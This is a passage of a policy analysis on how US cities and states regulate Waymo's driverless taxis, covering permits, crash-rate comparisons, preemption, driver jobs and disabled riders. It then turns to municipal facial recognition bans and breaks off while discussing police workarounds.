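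The city and its county transportation authority (SFCTA) asked the California Court of Appeal to overturn Waymo's permit. Waymo had about 250 cars registered in San Francisco at the time, and they objected that it could add more at any time, The Robot Report wrote. At the hearing in November 2024, the city's lawyers argued that "there are no guardrails", Atkins reported in *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval* (2024). Trips by driverless and other automated services in the city did grow, from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, according to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*.

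The court upheld the permit on 14 January 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*, largely because courts defer to the CPUC. California's constitution created the commission, so judges presume that its findings are correct and overturn them only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did". The city therefore had to show that the decision was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that another would have been better.

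Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* reports that the court rejected San Francisco's arguments against the permit. The city mainly argued that the commission had looked after passengers and ignored everyone else on the street. The court answered that the commission had chosen this focus in a 2020 decision that nobody had challenged, and that it could reasonably rely on the DMV, which knew far more about road safety. The city also argued that such a controversial permit needed a fuller procedure than a written application, but the court held that the commission could choose its own procedure. The commission denies or revokes a carrier's permit over traffic violations only when they are repeated or egregious, and the court found no such violations.

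San Francisco had calculated that Waymo's cars were in more injury crashes per mile than average human drivers. The judges objected to this "extrapolated number", according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025). According to the commission's resolution, the city took six months of driving, an estimated 1.9 million miles, in which there were apparently two injury crashes. It scaled these up to 100 million miles and compared the result with a national average.

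Two crashes in 1.9 million miles is a rate of about 105 per 100 million miles. But because the count is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13 to 380. The crashes were also poor evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are. In one, another car hit a stationary Waymo from behind and fled. In the other, according to Waymo, nothing touched its car. Both cars had a safety driver on board, so neither crash happened in the driverless service that the permit was for.

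The comparison with a national average was probably the worst mistake, because that average includes many miles on quiet rural roads. Waymo now estimates that human drivers have 671 injury crashes per 100 million miles on the San Francisco streets its cars use. Compared with that estimate, the city's figure of 105 for Waymo would have made its cars look several times safer than human drivers.

The commission also had little evidence. It was encouraged that Waymo's driverless cars had not been in any injury crash in California. But according to Teoh and colleagues, those cars drove only 70,000 miles in San Francisco in 2022. At 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about half an injury crash over that distance, so a clean record was close to the expected result for ordinary drivers. In early 2023, neither government had enough data to show whether the cars were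 safer or more dangerous than people. With evidence that weak, the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof, and California's rules put it on the city.

### The state tightens its rules

On 20 December 2025 a large power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets, though he had no power to order it to.

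The state had already begun to respond to problems like these. San Francisco had failed to change the permit, but complaints from its public safety officials led the legislature to pass AB 1777 in 2024. The DMV started drafting new rules that August and adopted them on 28 April 2026.

| Problem | What the 2026 rules provide | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers to emergency calls | Company staff must respond within 30 seconds | DMV |
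| Cars entering emergency scenes | Officials can close an area electronically, and companies must direct cars to leave within two minutes | Local emergency officials |
| No driver to ticket | Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company | Police issue it, and the DMV decides what follows |
| Large or fast-growing fleets | Limits on fleet size, area, hours, speed or weather | DMV |
| No official count of stalled cars | Companies must report each one, with how long it was stuck | DMV |

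The electronic closure, known as geofencing, is the only item in the table that lets a city control the cars directly, and it lasts only as long as the emergency. The notices have limited force. An officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. The California DMV warned manufacturers that a company that fails to do so risks its permit. But the California Assembly Transportation Committee pointed out that the rules set no penalty for the traffic violation itself, whereas a human driver would get a fine and, after enough violations, lose their licence. The committee also pointed out that police need not send the DMV a copy, so it is unclear how they would check that a notice had arrived.

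The same rules also benefited the industry by lifting the DMV's ban on driverless lorries in California and ending the requirement that companies report each time a test driver or a fault switched off the automation.

The DMV used its new powers against Waymo within seven months. On 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction site incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The ban will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts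 Waymo Freeway Operations*.

The DMV acted before anyone was injured, whereas in 2023 it acted on Cruise's permits only after an injury. It could act earlier partly because it now had options besides negotiating a smaller fleet or taking Waymo off every road in California. Freeway speeds were another reason, since a car that strays into a work zone at 65 miles an hour can kill people. The people at risk also had close ties to the state, which runs the freeways and employs the officers the car tried to pass. San Francisco's officials had similarly complained for years about cars that got in the way of the city's own crews.

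California's order covers only the state's roads, but Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin while it reviewed its performance, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). A large state's rule seems to have spread to other states without action by Congress, although Waymo may simply have concluded that the same software would make the same mistakes in Arizona. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California over safety once that year, as Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

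### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Evidence on injuries is much better now than what the city or the commission had in 2023. Waymo publishes a comparison that covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and compares them with police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human figures upward, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

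| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The difference is larger for crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo had about three of these, while human drivers would have had 58.

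An independent study by Teoh and colleagues also found a large reduction. They read the narratives of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies' cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers have no obvious reason to favour Waymo, and they left out trivial bumps that human drivers seldom report.

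The two comparisons disagree about San Francisco. Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction there, the largest of any of its cities. The insurance institute's study shows a 35% reduction, the smallest of the three cities for which Streetsblog SF (2026) gave results, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Waymo's figures here are for injuries, while the institute's include damage to vehicles. Streetsblog SF suggested that inconsistencies over which crashes count as police-reportable might explain the low number. The institute also used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, which in San Francisco are probably the busier and more dangerous ones. Waymo's own crash rate varies fairly little from city to city, so most of the variation in its results comes from the human benchmark. The cars are very likely safer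 than the average driver in San Francisco, but the exact figure of 90% is not very reliable.

Waymo's figures leave out freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a useful comparison, so they can't be used to judge whether the DMV's freeway ban was justified. Waymo has also driven too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths alone. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says no public data would allow a comparison with taxi drivers. The figures therefore show the effect of replacing an average car with a Waymo, which may differ from the effect of replacing a professional driver.

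### Blocked streets and injuries

A Waymo that stops in the road counts in these figures only if someone crashes into it. The 1,593 stops during the December 2025 power cut would not have changed the company's injury rate if no one had hit a stationary car. A car that holds up a fire engine may seriously harm someone in a burning building, but that harm won't appear in a crash report. Waymo can therefore have an excellent injury record even if San Francisco has a legitimate complaint about blocked streets.

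Reports of the two harms also reach different officials. Drivers and residents call 911 about a stalled car, and bus controllers and fire crews have to work around it, so the city knows within minutes. Crash reports go to NHTSA and the DMV. Before the 2026 rules, the DMV heard about stalled cars only through social media and the news. The city and the state therefore seemed to have different priorities partly because their officials had different information.

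The city and the state each considered both obstruction and injuries, though San Francisco's arguments about injuries were weak. In 2023 the CPUC called unplanned stops hazardous but declined to act on them. By November 2026 the DMV, without waiting for an injury, was restricting Waymo because its cars had driven where they shouldn't.

Waymo's figures also weaken the idea that cities object because the benefits go elsewhere. Multiplying the gap between the two crash rates by the miles driven in each area gives 841 fewer injury crashes across all five areas, about 500 of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of the people spared lived outside the city, but a government that counted only its own residents would still have had a strong reason to welcome the cars. San Francisco could not have known this in 2023. The evidence was much stronger by August 2025, when Lurie's administration let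 Waymo carry passengers on Market Street, but the city also had a new mayor, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence or the change of mayor explains the decision.

Nobody has yet measured blocked streets and prevented injuries on a common scale. The new reports on stalled cars should help, because they record how long each car was stuck and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. Companies must now also report their mileage to the DMV, so the agency could calculate each company's rate of stoppages. San Francisco would then no longer have to rely on 911 calls to make its case.

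## City attempts to stop or set conditions on driverless taxis

Minneapolis came closer than San Francisco to keeping driverless taxis out, because Minnesota had no law that gave the decision to the state. In October 2026 the Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance requiring a paid human in every driverless taxi, but the mayor vetoed it. Other cities have tried permits, fees, studies and appeals to their state. State law largely determined which of these a city could try.

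### What state law leaves to cities

Some states have taken the decision away from cities. *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide by the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), names Florida and Texas as states that explicitly forbid cities to regulate any part of a driverless taxi service. A 2015 Tennessee statute stops cities from banning a car merely because it has self-driving technology. California achieves much the same result by running the permit system itself.

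In July 2026, Pickar reported in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* that none of the 12 US cities with driverless taxis could regulate them. The 12 include Phoenix, where Waymo has driven more miles than anywhere else. More than 16 states had overridden city law on driverless taxis. Companies may have chosen these cities partly because the cities couldn't stop them, so there is little evidence yet of how a city with the power to regulate would treat a service already running on its streets.

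In a few states, most clearly Minnesota, the law doesn't address driverless cars. Most of Minnesota's driving laws assume that a car has a driver who can take responsibility after a crash. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports that some Minneapolis council members concluded that companies could run driverless cars because no law forbade it, while Scott Dibble, who chairs the state Senate's transport committee, concluded that they couldn't. It is also unclear whether a Minnesota city has the authority to regulate them. Neither Waymo nor Minneapolis could be sure of winning if the other sued.

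A third group of cities has its own permit powers. Portland, Oregon, has had permit rules for automated vehicles since 2018, though the state could override them. Washington, D.C., is not part of a state, but Congress can overturn its laws.

### The Minneapolis ordinance

Waymo began testing in Minneapolis and St. Paul in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a driver in the front seat, according to Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026). Within weeks, several Minneapolis council members said they wanted to stop Waymo. They expected driverless cars to put thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers, most of them immigrants, out of work. The city's East African community relies heavily on this work, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars* (2025). One member, Jamal Osman, wrote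 that driverless fleets would shift "wealth out of our city" (quoted in Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout*). His complaint fits the boundary explanation well, since he counts money that leaves Minneapolis as a loss.

The state legislature considered the question before the council did. H.F. 3513, a bill by the Republican Jon Koznick, would have let companies run cars with nobody inside once the state transport department had authorised them. According to Burress's *Bill Summary H.F. 3513* (2026), the bill would also have barred cities from adding requirements or charging for licences and permits, with an exception for airports. A rival bill, which unions supported, would have banned the cars until an advisory board had studied them, and would have required a human safety operator in each one.

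Koznick's bill failed in its first committee on 4 March 2026. Republicans voted down several amendments from Minnesota's Democrats, the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), including a requirement to offer wheelchair-accessible cars. No DFL member then voted for the bill, although it had a DFL co-sponsor, according to Mass Transit's *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles* (2026). Talks continued, but according to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026), Dibble called the bar on local rules a "non-starter", and Koznick said the same of requiring a human driver. The legislature passed no bill on driverless cars that spring.

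In September four of the council's thirteen members proposed an ordinance that would require driverless taxi companies to have a city licence. Companies would also have to pay a licensed driver at least the minimum wage to sit in each car, within reach of the steering and brakes. The rules would start in October 2027, which supporters said would leave time to study the cars and adjust the details.

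At the public hearing on 22 September, Abdurshad Mohammed, an Uber and Lyft driver, told the council that his earnings went to local shops, petrol and rent. Robin Wonsley, who co-authored the ordinance, spoke first about job losses but also wanted more information on safety. She mentioned Waymo cars elsewhere that had caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and passed stopped school buses.

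The Minneapolis City Council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and by the next day Mayor Jacob Frey had explained his veto on television, according to Longworth's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). Before the vote, Frey's spokesperson had described the ordinance as a ban in disguise that would tempt the state to override the city, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Waymo had called it a "de facto ban".

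Those who said the ordinance would work as a ban were probably right. A driverless taxi company saves money mainly by not paying drivers, and the ordinance would have made it pay someone for every hour a car was in service. If Waymo had launched anyway, the new jobs would have been minimum-wage jobs monitoring a self-driving car. The ordinance was much more likely to protect existing drivers by discouraging Waymo from launching than by creating those jobs.

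On 15 October the council failed to override the veto. The vote was 7–5 in favour, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*, but an override needs nine votes. Wonsley promised to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Waymo was still testing with people at the wheel and had not begun taking customers.

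### Why the council and the mayor disagreed

The council majority and the mayor represent the same city and had the same legal powers, so the level of government can't explain why they disagreed. Party doesn't easily explain it either, because the split in Minneapolis was largely between progressives and more moderate politicians on the left. In the legislature, the vote on Koznick's bill did follow party lines.

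Geography may have played a part. Council members represent wards and Mayor Frey represents the whole city, so drivers who live close together could matter much more to their council member than to him. This would be the boundary problem at a smaller scale. It is a guess, and checking it would require comparing the votes with where drivers live.

Frey's objection was also partly tactical. A mayor could care about drivers' jobs as much as Wonsley does and still veto an ordinance that seemed likely to provoke the state into overriding the city, so the veto is weak evidence of how much weight Frey gave to jobs.

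The warning about preemption had a recent precedent. In March 2024 the council voted 10 to 3 to override Frey's veto of an ordinance that raised pay for Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council overrides Frey’s veto on ordinance boosting rideshare driver pay*, 2024). Two months later the state passed its own law on drivers' pay and barred cities from regulating it. In City of Minneapolis' *Ward 2 updates*, Wonsley, Osman and a third council member called this preemption a "historic betrayal" by the governor. But they also said that the state law gave drivers a 20% raise and would not have existed if the council had not acted first.

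By their account, the council lost its authority and the drivers still ended up better off. This account is obviously self-interested, but the order of events supports it. The same tactic might work less well on driverless cars. The state could settle a pay dispute by choosing a number between the two sides' offers, but a car either has a human operator on board or doesn't. A compromise would have to involve something else, such as a delay, a cap on the fleet or money for displaced drivers.

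Minneapolis would have risked preemption even if it had held off on its ordinance, because Koznick's bill had proposed barring local rules six months before anyone introduced the ordinance. The 2024 law could also be a problem for any future ordinance if courts decide that a driverless service is the kind of ride company the law covers.

The state fight in Minnesota fits the common explanation poorly. Local chapters of the Teamsters, the Service Employees International Union and the AFL-CIO all campaigned at the Capitol, and job losses were among the main reasons the legislature deadlocked. State politicians paid a lot of attention to a concentrated harm once organised groups raised it, as the lobbying explanation predicts.

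### Boston, Portland, New York and Washington

Boston councillors had proposed almost the same rule as Minneapolis a year earlier, although Rogelberg wrote that no other city had done so. Their ordinance of October 2025 would ban driverless cars from the streets until the city had studied the effect on ride-share drivers' jobs and set up permits. Even then, each car would need a human operator able to intervene, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). The council had not passed any such rules by July 2026. Axios listed Boston's mayor, Michelle Wu, among the progressive Democrats opposing Waymo, so the councillors may face less resistance at city hall than Wonsley did.

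Portland is revising its 2018 permit rules. At a committee meeting in July 2026, councillors discussed caps on fleet size, limits on where cars may pick up passengers, compulsory data sharing, a charge per mile and a fee to retrain drivers who lose their jobs. Mitch Green said the retraining fees would have to be large. Sameer Kanal preferred a ban and said a rule requiring a human driver in every vehicle could be written in six words. The committee planned to send its proposals to the full council in the autumn.

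Portland's councillors feared preemption as much as Frey did, but they wanted rules in place before the state legislature meets in 2027, while Frey wanted to avoid passing any that might provoke the state. The experience of 2024 slightly favours Portland's approach, at least for a city that cares more about the eventual state law than about keeping its own powers.

Oregon legislators had already tried to put the state in charge of permits and leave cities little control, but their bill, House Bill 4085, failed in early 2026. BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill* reports that 60 people testified against it and 14 in favour, and that none of its eight sponsors represented Portland, the city Waymo wanted to enter. Besley and Coate worried about this situation, in which legislators decide for a place whose voters can't vote them out. But the sponsors may have backed the bill simply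 because they liked the technology.

City officials in Portland weren't hostile to driverless taxis. Jacob Sherman of the transport bureau expected them to replace Uber and Lyft eventually, and wanted more time to write the rules. Councillors considered widespread harms as well as concentrated ones. Tiffany Koyama Lane worried about mass surveillance by the cars' cameras, which would affect nearly everyone who used the streets.

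Unlike Texas, New York restricts driverless cars through state law. As of December 2025, the law required a human operator behind the wheel, so New York City couldn't have allowed a driverless taxi service. The city could allow tests, and in August 2025 its transport department gave Waymo a permit for up to eight cars with a trained specialist at the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed expanding automated vehicles beyond New York City, but withdrew the proposal in February 2026. Drivers' unions kept pressing for limits. Because the state restricts driverless taxis everywhere under this pressure, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that only cities attend to lost jobs.

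Washington, D.C., also required a human operator in December 2025. Waymo said then that officials were drafting a more favourable law and that the company would be ready to launch in 2026. In July 2026 Pickar still listed Washington among the cities trying to pass rules.

### California's local control bill

California came fairly close to giving its cities some of the power that San Francisco had asked for in its lawsuit. SB 915, by state senator Dave Cortese, would have let cities of at least 250,000 people cap the number of driverless taxis, restrict their hours, set maximum fares and fine companies for traffic violations. It would not have let them ban cars that operated safely. The state Senate passed the bill 26 to 9.

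It ran into trouble in the Assembly in June 2024. In California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915* (2024), the committee's staff accepted that there were "legitimate concerns" about the state's regulators, but thought that the bill would impose outdated taxi rules on a new kind of service. They argued against its main provisions one by one:

- Maximum fares protect people who hail a taxi without knowing the price, whereas an app shows the price in advance.
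- A citywide cap limits cars even in places and at times with no congestion. Charges for driving in busy areas would deal with congestion more precisely.
- The state already required $5 million of insurance, five times what it required of companies such as Uber, and regular vehicle inspections.
- Cities that set their own fines could be tempted to write tickets for the revenue.

The committee recommended striking the local powers from the bill, and the bill never became law. The arguments about fares and inspections are strong. The one about congestion is weaker from a city's point of view, because the city would give up a crude measure for a better one that it may not have. None of the four arguments addresses cars that block fire engines, which was the cities' main complaint. The San Francisco Fire Department had reported at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024 in which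 driverless cars interfered with its work.

The staff also listed protecting taxi drivers' economic interests among the traditional purposes of taxi regulation, but did not discuss it further. That omission and their emphasis on cheap, available rides fit the common explanation. The votes fit it less well, since nearly three-quarters of the senators who voted had been willing to give cities the power.

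Organised labour lost this time. The California Labor Federation and the state's firefighters' union sponsored the bill, and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance supported it. Waymo, Uber, Tesla and dozens of business associations opposed it. A group benefits less from having an office in the state capital when its opponents have one too. Local governments, including Los Angeles and Oakland, mostly supported the bill, but the City of Norwalk and the Town of Danville opposed it.

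Without such a law, other Californian cities can do little more than complain. In September 2026, after months of headlines about driverless taxis impeding emergency crews, San Diego's city council called for more safeguards on them (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). The call did not bind Waymo or the state. In November, after the state barred Waymo from freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials again asked for more control (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). Like San Francisco's complaints, San Diego's were more about emergencies and public transport than jobs.

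### What drivers stand to lose

Estimates of how many jobs are at risk vary widely because they cover different places and occupations. Wonsley spoke of thousands of ride-share drivers in Minneapolis. Erin Maye Quade, the state senator who co-wrote the unions' bill, said that more than 100,000 Minnesotans drive for a living, including couriers and lorry drivers. Our Streets, a Minnesota advocacy group, cites a 2019 US Department of Commerce figure of 3.8 to 4.5 million jobs nationally in which driving is the main task.

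These figures count the people whose work a machine might one day do, not the number forecast to lose it. A taxi service that runs in a dozen or so cities doesn't yet threaten long-distance lorry drivers. Many ride-share drivers work part-time, so the number of drivers is higher than the number of full-time jobs their work amounts to.

Driverless cars had less than 1% of the US ride-share market in 2025, and Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, projected about 8% by 2030, according to Rogelberg. If the number of trips stayed the same and every driverless trip replaced one with a human driver, drivers would lose about 8% of their trips nationally. They would lose fewer if the cars attracted new passengers. But the losses would be much heavier in the cities where companies concentrate their fleets, which is where a council might want to act.

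There is little evidence of how driverless taxis have affected drivers so far. Driver unions say the cars are reducing demand for their trips, which is plausible in San Francisco, where the cars are common. A convincing test would compare changes in drivers' trips and hourly earnings after Waymo arrived with changes over the same period in similar cities it had not entered. Uber and Lyft have the necessary records, but Uber isn't a neutral party because it runs services with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta. Minneapolis had asked its staff to look into possible job losses and expected a report in October 2026. The council passed its ordinance on October 1 of that year.

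In a survey by researchers at the University of California San Diego, 85% of people said driverless cars would cause unemployment among ride-share and delivery drivers. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* reports that the researchers found more worry about jobs than about safety. Safety fears are also common. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

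The 85% figure suggests that many people besides drivers are concerned about drivers losing their jobs. A politician at any level of government who votes to protect drivers may therefore be following general opinion as much as giving in to a small lobby. The figure doesn't measure support for a ban, though, because a person can expect job losses and still want the cars.

### Safety, disabled riders and neighbouring cities

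The most serious harm from keeping driverless taxis out is probably the injuries they would have prevented. At the crash rates Waymo has published for Phoenix, its cars would prevent about 14 injury crashes for every 10 million miles they drove in place of people. At its average rates for all five areas, they would prevent about 31. They might prevent fewer in Minneapolis, because none of those areas has winters like Minnesota's. The ordinance would have caused this harm only if Waymo had stayed away because of it, and only from the date the company was ready to launch.

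Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency until 2024, told Oregon legislators that driverless taxis should be judged by whether they reduce traffic deaths, and that so far they don't. Waymo has driven too few miles to show whether its cars reduce deaths, but the reduction in injuries is hard to dismiss. Tumlin had better grounds for his other complaints, which were that the cars pick up passengers in cycle lanes, that they endanger others when they get confused and stop, and that the company gave the city no data.

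Disabled people have a large stake in these decisions, for different reasons. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, told the Minneapolis council that drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly, and that blind people with service animals report the same problem. A driverless car would remove that kind of discrimination. Cole Davies, who can't drive because of epileptic seizures, told Minnesota legislators that he had to rely on his wife for transport and that his career had suffered.

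Driverless taxis may not help people who use wheelchairs. Cassie Wilson, a wheelchair user who works for the campaign group 1000 Friends of Oregon, pointed out that the Oregon bill did not require accessible vehicles. Waymo offered to refer wheelchair users to other services, which Wilson described as unusable or unreliable. Tumlin added that driverless cars were weakening San Francisco's regulated taxis, the main service for disabled people there. Disability Rights California supported SB 915, and the National Federation of the Blind of California opposed it. A requirement for accessible cars, which SB 915 included, would meet much of the objection about wheelchair access without banning driverless taxis.

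Separate city rules can also complicate trips between cities. In the week of the failed override, the council in St. Paul, which borders Minneapolis, told its planning commission to study driverless cars and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and worker protection, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push* (2026). If Minneapolis required a monitor and St. Paul did not, a company would need one for any trip between the two cities or would have to stop offering those trips.

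Differences between cities matter more for some rules than for others. A company can easily pay different fees in two cities, and its software can keep cars off certain streets at certain hours. But it can't add a monitor to a car halfway across a bridge if only the city on the far side requires one. SB 915 would have reduced the problem by letting smaller cities adopt ordinances that were substantially consistent with a large neighbour's. But San Francisco and Oakland are both above the population threshold, so they could still have set different hours.

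### What cities can do without a permit power

A city that can't refuse a driverless taxi service still controls some things the service needs. NACTO's guide recommends several of the measures below.

| Tool | What a city can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb rules | Say where cars may pick up and drop off, and ticket illegal stopping | The state may forbid rules aimed only at driverless cars |
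| Fees | Recover the cost of kerb space, staff time and training fire crews | The state may ban or restrict them |
| Data agreements | Ask for fleet size, service area, incidents and miles driven with and without passengers | Companies seldom agree unless a permit requires it |
| The city's own records | Log complaints, add a driverless car box to crash forms and count cars on video | Misses whatever nobody reports or films |
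| Planning approval | Use decisions on charging depots to obtain data | Works only when a company needs a new site |
| Airport access | Set terms for entering city property | Covers only the airport |

Planning approval may be the most useful of these for getting data, because most of the companies run electric cars and need somewhere to charge them. A city that only asks for the data has less to offer in return. The Mobility Data Specification, a free standard that cities and companies developed together, lets a company report where its vehicles are without identifying passengers. Cities can also use it to send out the boundaries of an emergency or a street closure in a form that the cars can read.

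Besides covering costs, fees could discourage traffic and compensate drivers. The League of Oregon Cities wants a road charge on driverless taxis because they are electric and so don't pay the fuel tax that helps maintain the streets. San Francisco already taxes unshared rides at a higher rate, which discourages some traffic without capping the size of any fleet. Portland's retraining fee would go further and compensate drivers, who lose the most. A council that charged such a fee could accept the cars without ignoring the drivers, but it would need a good estimate of their losses to set the amount.

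State legislators can also take these tools away. The failed Minnesota bill would have banned local fees outside airports, while Oregon's would have let cities charge driverless taxis only where they already charged companies such as Uber. NACTO advises transport departments to bring police and fire chiefs when asking a state for more control, because the chiefs' accounts of blocked emergency crews tend to be more persuasive.

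## Facial recognition bans and what they reach

In 2019, San Francisco banned its own employees from using facial recognition. The city needed the state's help to limit driverless taxis, but it could impose this ban without anyone's permission because it applied to the city's own staff. The ban did not cancel any company's state permit, and no state or national law prevented it.

Police give the software a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software searches a database for similar faces and returns a list of candidates. An officer then decides whether one of them is the suspect. This was already common by 2019. Fortune (2019) cited a 2016 Georgetown Law study that found one in two Americans was in a face database that police could search.

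Other cities followed San Francisco, many of them after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, a trade association counted 21 cities or counties in 11 states with bans on police use by 2024, plus the state of Vermont.

### San Francisco's ordinance, clause by clause

San Francisco's ban is one sentence in a long surveillance ordinance. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information obtained from it. "Obtain" covers free trials as well as purchases, "retain" covers systems the police already had, and "access" covers an officer who logs in to someone else's system. The words about information matter most for what happened later,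 because they cover an officer who receives the results without using the software.

The ordinance treats other surveillance tools more leniently. A department that wants licence plate readers, for example, must publish an impact report and a policy for their use, and the Board of Supervisors then votes on the policy. For facial recognition, the Board decided in advance that the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits".

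The District Attorney and the Sheriff can opt out of the ordinance for investigations and prosecutions by certifying in writing that they need a particular technology. They must explain how the ordinance would obstruct their work, or declare that explaining this would itself obstruct it. The ban does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port.

A department may keep and use a match it received by accident if it did not ask for the match and records it in its surveillance report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* pointed out that this exception assumes private companies, which the ordinance does not cover, will keep using facial recognition software.

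San Francisco's definition of facial recognition was so broad that it included the feature that unlocks a phone. All eleven supervisors voted in December 2019 to fix this. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) lets departments own a device with built-in facial recognition if they need the device for something else, do not use the feature and cannot delete it.

The same amendment weakened enforcement. Anyone affected by a violation must give the city written notice and 30 days to correct it before suing, and can then ask a court to order compliance but not to award damages. This procedure could work against a department that has installed a forbidden system, but it is of little use against an officer who asked for a single search two years earlier, because there is nothing left to correct.

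### Private businesses in Portland and Illinois

Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020, when its council unanimously passed two ordinances, according to the City of Portland. One banned city bureaus from using facial recognition, and the other banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops, hotels and restaurants.

The rule on businesses, the City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, covers searches that compare one face with a collection of stored images. It makes exceptions for businesses that need facial recognition to comply with another law, for people unlocking their own devices, and for face detection in social media apps. A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 for each day the violation lasted.

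Organised businesses fought the proposal. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reported that Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, and the council granted none of them. This was entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's sense, because the burden fell on a few firms. But $12,000 is little money for Amazon, so it may not have tried hard.

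Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get written permission before it collects a scan of someone's face, fingerprint or iris. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they need not show any injury beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested names for people in users' photographs. In 2024 the legislature limited the damages, so a company that scans the same employee every morning no longer owes a separate sum for each scan.

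The Illinois law exempts government agencies, so it does not restrict the police searches that San Francisco banned. It did affect police indirectly, through a lawsuit against Clearview AI, a company that has collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide, and to any state or local agency in Illinois for five years. The Illinois law therefore changed what a company sold in every state, as California's car emission standards once did, while Portland's rule does not even reach a shopping centre in the next suburb.

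### Asking another police force to search

A city's ban on facial recognition by its own police does not bind police in the next town. In a cross-border workaround, officials use a restricted system through another government or agency that the local rule does not cover. MacMillan (2024), reporting for The Washington Post, found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had done this repeatedly.

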